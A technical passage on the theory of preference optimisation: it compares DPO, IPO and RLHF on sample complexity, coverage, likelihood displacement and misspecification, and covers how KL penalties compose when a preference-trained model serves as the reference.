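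r_(k+1)² is of order (e^(4βR) d/(λβ²n)) · C(r_k)

for d features.

Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the weights start at a distance of 5, and the batch is large enough to reduce the bound to 2 in the first round. The next three rounds reduce it to 0.10, 0.015 and 0.014, close to the floor of 0.0135 set by the batch size. Four batches drawn from the starting model would reduce it only to 1.0, and reaching 0.014 would take about 21,000.

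In general, the batch must exceed order C(R) · d e^(4βR)/λ. The error then shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds until it reaches the floor. Considering only coverage, R and the target distance ε, and taking βR to be about 1, the total numbers of pairs are of order

- C(R)/ε² when all pairs come from the starting model, and
- (R²/ε² + C(R)) log(R/ε) when each round samples from the current policy.

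A matching lower bound shows that the product C(R)/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that uses only pairs from the starting model. Since ε is a distance between weights and its square bounds the KL divergence, both expressions have the fast rate described earlier. The improvement is that coverage becomes a separate term, as in the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues.

The required batch is largest at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Kim, Yun and colleagues therefore suggest smaller batches in between. They also construct a fixed set of exploratory responses. Mixing these with the policy's own responses would remove the coverage term and let training finish in two rounds. Computing this set requires optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

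The theorem is useless as a guide to batch sizes. Since λ is at most 1/d, the explicit factor 52e^(4βR)d/λ is at least 45 billion for 4,000 features and βR = 1, even before it is multiplied by coverage. The theorem also assumes that the loss is minimised exactly in every round, which the PL argument can justify only for log-linear policies.

### Experiments with fresh pairs

On the TL;DR summarisation task, Kim, Yun and colleagues trained a Pythia model for five rounds, with a larger reward model as the annotator. Both the reward and the win rate rose with each round. When the model was instead trained for five passes over the first round's pairs, performance levelled off early and then declined. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0 to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 over three rounds. Three passes of ordinary DPO gave a score of 41.3.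 The two methods scored similarly on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The summarisation comparison holds the amount of training roughly equal, but the on-policy run used five times as many labelled pairs. The theorem is about the number of labels, so testing it would require giving the offline method the same number of labelled pairs from the starting model.

Keeping the original reference model also matters. REBEL, a related method that fits log ratios to reward differences by least squares, resets the reference to the latest policy after every round. As with the resets described earlier, K exact rounds amount to a penalty of β/K, so the policy eventually puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. In the chat experiment, REBEL's score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while a version that corrects for the accumulated reward reached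 44.1. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless recommend resets, and prove that the number of samples and gradient steps an on-policy version of REBEL needs depends on the starting model's coverage. They want the highest expected reward, so their recommendation doesn't contradict Kim, Yun and colleagues, who want the optimum for a particular β.

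### Better responses and the gradient

If sampling from a better policy helps, one might go further and train on the best of several responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, first show what drives the update for a single response. To first order, the change in its log ratio is proportional to how often it appears in the data, multiplied by

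(its true chance of winning) − (the chance implied by the current policy).

If the policy assigns too low a probability to a good response, training makes a large update to raise it each time the response appears, but makes no such update if the response never appears. The derivation assumes that each response's log ratio can be adjusted independently.

To measure the effect of quality, they use a toy model in which a response is a single number, the policy is a normal distribution, and the reward is minus the squared distance from a target. One response in each pair is the best of K samples and the other is an ordinary sample. Using these pairs instead of pairs of ordinary samples multiplies the curvature of the loss by (1 + q)/2, where q is the average squared distance of the best response from the policy's mean, in units of the policy's variance.

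When the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the target and K is very large, q is about 9 and the curvature is five times as large. Close to the target, q is at most about 0.5, so the curvature falls to three quarters or less. Selecting the best of K thus speeds up learning early and slows it late. The paper makes a similar claim about the size of the gradient, but proves only an upper bound, and a larger upper bound does not imply a larger gradient.

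On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples gave a win rate of 52.7% over DPO on the original data. After a second round of replacement and training, the model beat the first-round model 52.1% of the time and the original 58.6% of the time. These gains are modest, and the second-round model also had more training.

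### What fails in a transformer

The argument first fails because the normalising sums do not all cancel. A language model has one such sum for every token, and two responses share these sums only up to the first token where they differ. The later sums stay in the margin, so the loss need not be convex even if training changes only the last layer. Im and Li avoided this by assuming one-token responses.

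When fine-tuning changes all the layers, the log probabilities are not linear in the weights. For small changes, one can linearise them around the starting weights, as *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does. The loss is then again that of a logistic regression, with the gradients of the log probabilities as features. *ActiveDPO* (2025) cautions that the theory behind this approximation was developed mainly for fully connected networks and extends only partly to transformers. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes the model's outputs linear by training an update direction around frozen weights, which changes the model as well as the analysis.

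Shared parameters cause a different problem. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the updates to the preferred and rejected responses interact through the inner product of their gradients. In its experiment, the log probability of preferred responses rose slowly and then fell. Kim, Bai and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other, as their theorem predicts, but a step on the whole dataset lowered the probability of many preferred responses. If the gradients of different pairs nearly cancel while the loss is still high, the PL condition fails.

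Some theorists assume the condition directly. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a layer-by-layer version and argues that it suits networks with far more parameters than data. Without the condition, smoothness guarantees only that the average squared gradient over T steps falls like 1/T, as *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for neural policies in general. Training could still stop at a poor stationary point.

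Even a very large network doesn't satisfy the PL condition for DPO if it can fit every label, because the loss then approaches its minimum only as the margins grow without bound. For a single pair, half the squared slope of the loss divided by the loss itself is 0.12 at a margin of 1 but only 0.00002 at a margin of 10, so no fixed positive μ works. The loss then falls roughly like 1/t, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many steps. The weight bound B in the theorem of Nika and colleagues prevents this. Developers rarely impose such a bound and usually stop after a few passes over the data, so the resulting policy depends on when they stop.

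## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

A policy can minimise the DPO loss and still be far from the reference model, because the loss does not directly penalise divergence. In the loss, β only scales the margins of the recorded pairs, so it has no direct effect on any other response. When one response wins every recorded comparison, β does not limit the margin either.

### Responses that always win

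Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p. Write h for the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of A over B. The average DPO loss on this pair is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh),

which is smallest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. At β = 0.1, a win rate of 90% gives h = 22 nats, which multiplies the odds by 3.5 billion. At a win rate of 100% there is no finite minimum, because a larger h always lowers the loss. This is equally true at β = 10. The penalty weight then affects only how fast the margin grows.

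Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples make this common. If the true win rate is 80%, three annotators will all choose the better response 51% of the time. With a single verdict per pair, the observed win rate is always 100%. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that the RLHF optimum need not minimise the DPO loss, because widening the margin beyond the true reward difference can lower the loss further. The paper proposes a constrained form of RLHF to fix this.

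In one of Azar and colleagues' experiments, the data contained one comparison for each pair among three responses, and one response won both its comparisons. DPO ended up always giving that response, at every β they tried. If a response loses every comparison, its probability goes to zero. RLHF would have the same problem if its reward model fitted the data perfectly. Azar and colleagues think RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite.

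Their fix, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with a win rate w(y), the probability that y beats a response drawn from the policy that collected the data. IPO maximises the average of w under π, minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimum as π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β), up to normalisation. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the earlier bound π/π_ref ≤ e^(1/β) applies. The loss for one recorded preference is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log-ratio margin of the preferred response over the other.

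For two responses that appear equally often in the data, the best margins at β = 0.1 are:

| Win rate of A | DPO margin (nats) | IPO margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum if the policy can take any form and the data-collecting policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference model.

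One drawback is that IPO barely distinguishes strong preferences from very strong ones, and doesn't distinguish them at all when each pair has only one preference label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that the single target margin strengthens the training signal on pairs where the preference is slight and weakens it on pairs where the preference is clear.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit that the optimum also depends on which responses the data contain. Suppose people prefer A to B 99% of the time, C to B 90% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If all three appear equally often, C has the higher average win rate, 67% against 63% for A. If B makes up 80% of the sampled responses and A and C make up 10% each, A has the higher average, 88% against 83% for C.

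### Responses outside the data

Even when the loss has a finite minimum, it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose the reference model gives A and B probability 0.495 each and C probability 0.01. The data contain only comparisons of A and B, A wins 90% of them, and β = 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
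| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Most probability on A | 0.99 | 3 × 10^(−10) | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.69 |
| Most probability on C | 0.01 | 3 × 10^(−12) | 0.99 | 0.325 | 4.5 |

The last two policies both minimise the loss, but one of them nearly always gives a response that nobody has evaluated. If the reference probability of C were zero, the last divergence would be infinite. Azar and colleagues show that IPO has the same ambiguity, because its loss has infinitely many minimisers when the data never include one of three responses.

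The minimiser that training finds depends on the model. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would never change C's logit, and C's probability would fall to about 3 in 10 million as A's logit rose. In a network, training on A and B also changes C's logit through the shared weights.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this ambiguity can rule out any guarantee on the penalised objective. Their theorem assumes that the rewards DPO learns are nearly correct on average over the reference model's responses. If the reference model never gives some response that the policy can give, some policy meets this condition but has infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

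The construction lowers the implied reward of every response in the data by a small amount s. Each of these responses then has e^(−s/β) times its optimal probability, and the remaining probability goes to the response the reference model never gives. At β = 0.1, an error of s = 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to that response. With sampling from the full softmax, the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

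RLHF avoids the infinite divergence because it measures the penalty on the policy's own responses. If no learned reward exceeds R in size, the trained policy satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

The bound follows because the reference model has zero penalty, so a policy that beats it on the penalised objective can have a penalty of at most 2R, the largest possible gain in reward. The policy's divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 2R/β, which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. This limit is finite but, for the reasons given earlier, does not rule out a policy that favours very rare responses.

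Song and colleagues therefore add an online penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples responses from the current policy during training and subtracts λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the DPO objective, using a correct gradient estimate for the penalty. They prove that DPO has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if the KL divergence stays below 2R/β. The practical method does not enforce this limit, because R is unknown and developers have to choose λ by trial.

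In the example above, a penalty with even a tiny weight λ would select the minimiser that gives A 98% and C 2%. Both responses are then twice as likely as under the reference model, so the policy implicitly assigns them the same reward. The penalty limits drift from the reference model, but it isn't based on any information about C's quality.

On the TL;DR summarisation task, Song and colleagues found:

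| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO needs no reward model and no new labels, but it has to generate text during training, which DPO avoids. Its win rates were still below PPO's.

### When preferred responses become less likely

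DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses it trains on, while lowering that of the rejected ones even more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also occurs on test pairs.

It is sometimes desirable for DPO to lower the probability of the responses in its data. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose rewards are linear in two features, with data that compare only the first two. The published reward weights appear to be in the wrong order, since they make the third, unseen response the worst. With the order reversed, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The shared features let DPO infer that the third response is best, and at β = 1 its probability should rise from 33% to 99%, so both responses in the data must become less likely. When Song and colleagues removed the shared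 features in a simulation with 500 responses, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses but no longer favoured the good ones.

The cause of a harmful fall is easiest to see in a single gradient step. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that the two log probabilities change in proportion to

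‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l and g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, a small gradient step changes the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses in proportion to −0.2 and −2.8. The margin grows, although both responses become less likely. Jian and colleagues also state that the preferred response's probability always gains on the rejected one's, but this is true only of log probabilities. If the preferred response starts at 50% and the rejected one at 1%, a small step with these gradients lowers the preferred response's probability by more than the rejected one's.

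Razin and colleagues explain that, for one-token responses, a DPO step moves the model's final hidden state in the direction W_w − W_l, where W_w and W_l are the vectors that convert the hidden state into the logits of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The lost probability can therefore go to any other token whose vector points in that direction.

Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how common it is. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (1, 1), towards more affirmative and more common words. A step of (1, 1) raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 2.

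Something like this happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers, and measured the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results.

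For longer responses, they treat the hidden states as free parameters and derive a score for how strongly a pair should cause displacement:

s_w·s_l − ‖s_w‖²,

where s_w and s_l are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of each response. This is the expression of Jian and colleagues with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. To test the score, Razin and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs into groups of 512 by score and trained on each group separately. The ranking of the groups by score exactly matched their ranking by displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

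Displacement can also occur when the two responses are dissimilar. According to the first-order formula of Kim, Bai and colleagues, training lowers the probability of a response whenever the policy overestimates that response's chance of winning.

Displacement matters most for safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chatbots that already refused most harmful requests and sampled two answers to each of a set of harmful prompts. A judge model labelled the preferred answer in each pair, always preferring a refusal to a compliant answer. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO often had to make one refusal less likely relative to another. Despite these preferences, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

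Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the loss of refusals and raised refusal rates. Keeping more than 15% brought the problem back. The method takes one pass of the model over the data, but it discards most of the labels. No theorem guarantees that filtering by this heuristic score will preserve refusals.

Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall in refusals, but it raised them less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues explain theoretically why the extra term counteracts displacement. The term does not fix DPO's dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined loss has no single-policy guarantee without the convexity condition described earlier.

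Jian and colleagues combine supervised training with a penalty on max(0, ‖g_l‖ − ‖g_w‖). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a small step on a pair cannot lower the preferred response's probability if g_w is at least as long as g_l. The penalty encourages this condition but does not guarantee it, and steps on other pairs can still lower that probability. The penalty also requires differentiating through gradient norms, which adds computation to each step.

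### When the model cannot represent the optimum

If the network cannot represent π_opt, DPO and RLHF generally reach different policies, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the representable reward that best predicts the recorded comparisons, weighting each pair by how often it appears. RLHF with an accurate reward model instead finds the representable policy with the highest penalised reward.

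Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so every response has probability 1/3 and coverage is as good as possible. Working out the optima at β = 1 gives:

| Method and data | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward |
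|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost only first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

In the last row, the data correctly show that the first response beats the third. The model can fit this preference only by raising θ, which also makes the best response less likely, so DPO ends up worse than the reference model. This happens only when the comparison frequencies are very unequal, but DPO does worse than RLHF even when they are equal.

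The reward model can also be the weak component. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods on the penalised objective, with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

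Collecting new preference pairs from the current policy does not always close the gap in the lower left cell, even when the sampler is designed to make the DPO gradient resemble the RLHF gradient.

Shi and colleagues argue that this cell describes the more realistic failure for models of equal size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to how well the reference model's continuations would score. The policy's target therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model's behaviour.

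Experiments with GPT-2-large on a safety dataset tested the theory. RLHF did better than online DPO when half the policy's layers were frozen and the true reward was supplied. DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but RLHF had a weak reward model. These results match the predicted pattern, but the experiments were small and their true reward was a model, so they don't show how large the difference is in a current chatbot.

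Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO can need more data than reward learning when both models are adequate. In their two-token task, the reward depends on only k of d features. The squared error in the estimated reward is of order (k log d)/n for a suitable reward model and d/n for DPO. With 4,000 features, 5% of them relevant, the reward model's advantage is about 2.4-fold before constants. The estimator that achieves this must search over subsets of features, which is generally infeasible. The bound for their computationally efficient estimator is of order √((k log d)/n), which is larger than d/n at the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies.

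AuxDPO, the repair by Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response. It restricts these numbers to combinations that, to first order, would not change the RLHF solution. The adjusted rewards can then fit the comparisons exactly with θ at the RLHF solution.

They prove that this gets as close as desired to the RLHF policy when β is large enough. In the three-response example, AuxDPO gives θ = −1/(2β) if the data compare every pair of responses. At β = 10 this is −0.05, close to the exact value of −0.053. At β = 1 it is −0.5 instead of −1.0, and the average reward is 1.20 instead of 1.42. The theorem therefore covers only policies that stay very near the reference model.

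The practical version of AuxDPO adds two trainable adjustments per preference pair. A large network has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are usually linearly independent, and only zero adjustments satisfy the restriction exactly. In that case, AuxDPO can differ from DPO only because the code enforces the restriction through a finite penalty, and the theorem does not cover that penalty.

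The experimental gains were nevertheless large. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, compared with 27% after ordinary DPO and 25% before either kind of training.

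## Using a preference-optimised model as the reference

A second round of training with a KL penalty towards a preference-optimised model effectively adds the old preferences to the new reward. If both rounds reach their optimum, simple algebra gives the exact weight of the old preferences. The first round also makes the second harder to analyse, because it leaves the model with fewer likely responses and the reference contains the first round's errors.

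### The composition rule

Let π₀ be the original reference model. If the first stage reached its optimum for reward r₁ and penalty strength β₁, then π₁ is proportional to π₀ exp(r₁/β₁), and for any policy π

KL(π ‖ π₁) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[r₁]/β₁ + log Z₁.

The second stage maximises E_π[r₂] − β₂ KL(π ‖ π₁). Substituting the first line turns this, apart from a constant, into

E_π[r₂ + (β₂/β₁) r₁] − β₂ KL(π ‖ π₀).

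The two stages therefore produce the same policy as a single stage that starts from the original model and optimises both rewards at once. The earlier rule that K exact rounds amount to a penalty of β/K is the special case in which every round uses the same reward. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also proves this case.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time. The first stage gives a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With β₁ = 0.2, this raises the refusal rate to 97%. The second stage uses a helpfulness reward that is 0.5 higher for complying than for refusing.

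| β₂ | Weight on the old reward | Refusals, penalty towards the first-stage model | Refusals, penalty towards the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 93% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.001% |

At β₂ = 0.1, the old reward is weighted by one half, so refusing and complying have the same combined reward. The refusal rate therefore returns to 20%, even though the penalty favours staying close to a model that refuses 97% of the time.

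The first stage multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr₁/β₁), and the second multiplies them by exp(Δr₂/β₂), where Δr₁ and Δr₂ are the differences between the two responses' rewards. If both responses have the same r₂, the second stage does not change their odds, however small β₂ is.

With one reference, β₂ both limits the new training and sets the weight of the old reward. Using two references allows these to be controlled separately. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives exact solutions for such objectives and extends them to DPO. With a penalty of weight b₀ towards π₀ and one of weight b₁ towards π₁, the algebra above gives a combined reward of r₂ + (b₁/β₁) r₁ and a total penalty weight of b₀ + b₁.

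### Errors that come with the reference

If the first stage did not reach its optimum, the algebra still holds if β₁ log(π₁/π₀) replaces r₁. This implied reward includes all of the first stage's errors, such as reward-model errors and probability that DPO moved onto responses outside its data. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes the same point about repeated DPO, where bias from noisy preferences enters the next round's objective through the reference.

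Suppose the first-stage reward had an error Δ₁ and the second stage makes no errors at all. The combined reward is then off by (β₂/β₁)Δ₁, and the earlier approximation for small reward errors gives a gap of about

β₂ Var(Δ₁)/(2β₁²)

relative to the policy that the true rewards would have produced. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.1 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, this is 0.0125, and more second-stage data will not reduce it. A larger β₂ makes the inherited part worse, even though it shrinks the effect of the second stage's own errors.

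The usual theorems don't measure this loss. They compare the learned policy with the optimum for a given reference, so a policy can have a gap of zero and still carry a bad preference from the first round. Some inherited errors are also too large for the second stage to correct. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β₂ = 0.1, that stage can move the log odds by at most 10 nats, which is too little to reverse a mislabelled pair whose margin DPO pushed to 46 nats.

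Someone who fine-tunes a released chatbot usually has no access to the preference data it was trained on. If the earlier checkpoint is public, they can compute log(π₁/π₀) for any response and see what the first stage taught the model, but not which parts of it were supported by that data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses training from deployment logs alone, where each entry contains a prompt, the model's response and the user's edited version. The objective penalises divergence from the model that wrote the responses, and the analysis uses no data from that model's own training.

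One advantage of edits over sampled pairs is that the user writes the second response, so the data can include answers that the model would almost never produce. Misra and colleagues assume that a user turns any response into the best one with at least some minimum probability, which is a form of coverage that doesn't depend on the reference model.

### Coverage after a first round

If the target policy gives a response probability q and the reference gives it probability p, that response contributes q²/p to the coverage coefficient. For q = 0.5, it contributes 2.5 if p is 0.1 and 250 if p is 0.001. Shu and colleagues derive the corresponding bound for pass-or-fail rewards, where an optimal policy that succeeds with probability at least s has a coefficient of at least s²/p if the reference succeeds with probability p.

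Preference optimisation improves coverage of the responses it rewarded and worsens coverage of the others. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the third response's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.986, so its contribution for a target probability of 0.5 falls from 2.5 to 0.25. The first response's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.0003, and its contribution for the same target rises from 0.36 to about 800. A second round of fine-tuning is therefore easier to start if it refines the same preferences, and much harder if it requires responses that the first round discouraged.

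If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first stage reaches its exact optimum, π₀/π₁ is at most e^(1/β₁). The first round can therefore multiply any policy's coverage coefficient by at most 7.4 at β₁ = 0.5, or 22,000 at β₁ = 0.1. DPO training does not guarantee such a bound.

The second-stage optimum stays within a factor of e^(1/β₂) of its reference however concentrated that reference is, but the optimum itself depends on the reference. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0 and β₂ = 0.2. The optimal policy gives the good response a probability of 94% if the reference gave it 10%, but only 13% if the reference gave it 0.1%. The theorem still holds in the second case, but the developer probably doesn't want the resulting policy. Raising the 13% to 94% requires lowering β₂ to about 0.1, which raises the limit on the ratio of the optimum to the reference from 148 to about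 16,000.

The data requirements grow too. If the class of reward functions allows one response's reward to vary by itself, the squared coverage coefficient of Zhao and colleagues is at least 1/p. At β = 0.1, a fall in p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the lower limit on their first sampling stage from the order of 1,000 responses to 100,000. (Their two stages are two rounds of sampling around one fixed reference, so the theorem does not describe two rounds of training.)

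In the worst case that Kim and colleagues use for their fixed-data lower bound, the reference puts most of its probability on one response and the target is nearly uniform. A heavily optimised chatbot resembles this case whenever its next task calls for varied responses.

Such references can also give some responses almost no probability, which makes the assumptions behind DPO bounds harder to satisfy. The bounds in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* assume a limit on the implied reward β log(π/π_ref), with an even stronger condition for forward KL. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one half takes a log ratio of about 20. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes the same difficulty when training on successively harder pairs, where a fixed reference gives the preferred response almost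 no probability, and addresses it by updating the reference at each stage.

### Measured losses of diversity

Two 2026 studies measured diversity after each stage of openly documented training recipes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between their sentence embeddings. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures how surprising a base model finds the last of ten responses after reading the others, weighted by coherence. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

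| Model | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −32 | −9 | −1 |

Supervised training causes the largest loss of diversity in all three, so even the standard reference model has lost much of its diversity before preference training starts. The amount DPO removes seems to depend on how much is left. The Think model, which was trained on reasoning traces from only two teachers, had little left, and DPO slightly increased its diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity.

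Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. The narrowing accounted for 83% of the drop in variety on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

These scores are only loosely related to coverage. A second-stage target may depend on responses that appear once in 10,000 samples, and an average over ten or 16 samples contains almost no information about them. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) used a measure closer to the theory, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, it was two to five times lower after alignment, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2.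 Halving it over a 100-token response divides the effective number of responses by about 10^30. The comparison combines supervised training with RLHF, so it does not show which caused the reduction.

Yang and colleagues also found that giving a base model a short opening in the style of an aligned model similarly narrows its continuations. Much of the lost coverage may therefore come from the first few words, and answers that open differently may lose the most coverage.

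In real networks, coverage can shrink even on prompts where every response gets the same reward, although the closed form predicts no change there. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of answers even on questions the model had not solved, and that training eventually solved fewer questions than repeated sampling from the base model.

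### Limits set by the base model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of reward labels an algorithm needs from the number of responses it must generate. They consider policies that are log-linear in d features. Known algorithms need only about d²/ε² labels to reach a gap of ε, even with poor coverage, but no efficient implementation of them is known. Let C_max be the largest value of π_opt/π_ref. With rewards on a scale of 1, an algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must in the worst case generate at least order

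min(C_max, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

samples. The proof hides one good response that the reference rarely gives. The learner can draw about C_max responses until it turns up, or search through a number of parameter settings that is exponential in d.

At β = 0.1 and with 4,096 features, the middle term caps this bound at 148, so the bound is less alarming than C_max alone suggests. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few labels and has a computation time polynomial in C_max. It draws many responses from the reference and rejects most of them, both during training and whenever the finished policy answers a prompt. They prove that methods restricted to ordinary policies from the log-linear class cannot match it in polynomial time.

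*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage at a chosen sampling budget. Its coverage profile, Cov_N(π ‖ π̂), is the probability that a response from π is at least N times as likely under π as under the model π̂. For a task with pass-or-fail rewards, the shortfall of best-of-n sampling with about N samples is of the same order as this profile. KL divergence gives only a weak bound on the profile, KL(π ‖ π̂)/log(N/e). In a graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse while KL kept improving.

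Both analyses have a pretrained or supervised model in mind. Nothing in the definitions of Foster and colleagues excludes a preference-optimised one, so their lower bound also applies to a second stage, with C_max measured against π₁. The profile extends almost as easily because probability ratios multiply. After an exact first stage with rewards between 0 and 1,

Cov_M(π ‖ π₁) ≤ Cov_N(π ‖ π₀), where M = N e^(1/β₁),

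so the first round multiplies the sampling budget by at most e^(1/β₁). A theorem that follows both stages from finite data, with the first stage's errors and its effect on coverage included, appears to be missing. Even for one stage, Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

### References that move between rounds

Many recipes use each round's policy as the reference for the next, but most theory, including *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), keeps the reference and the penalty fixed. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a Gemma model scored 83.9% on grade-school mathematics problems with an updated reference and 79.9% with a fixed one, both at β = 0.1. The diversity of its solutions also fell rapidly. By the composition rule, the updated run had a weaker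 total penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the reference.

Moving the reference can improve coverage of rewarded responses before the next batch of sampling. Suppose a response with reward 1 has probability 0.001, all others have reward 0, and β = 0.5. Two exact rounds raise its probability to 0.7% and then 5%. Shu and colleagues' argument implies that drawing 100 samples in each of three rounds finds the response with probability 99.8%, compared with 26% for 300 samples from the original model. But the first 100 samples contain it only 10% of the time. Without an example, or a reward model that generalises from similar responses, the learner cannot take the exact first step. Shu and colleagues account for inexact steps with a drift term that adds up over the rounds.

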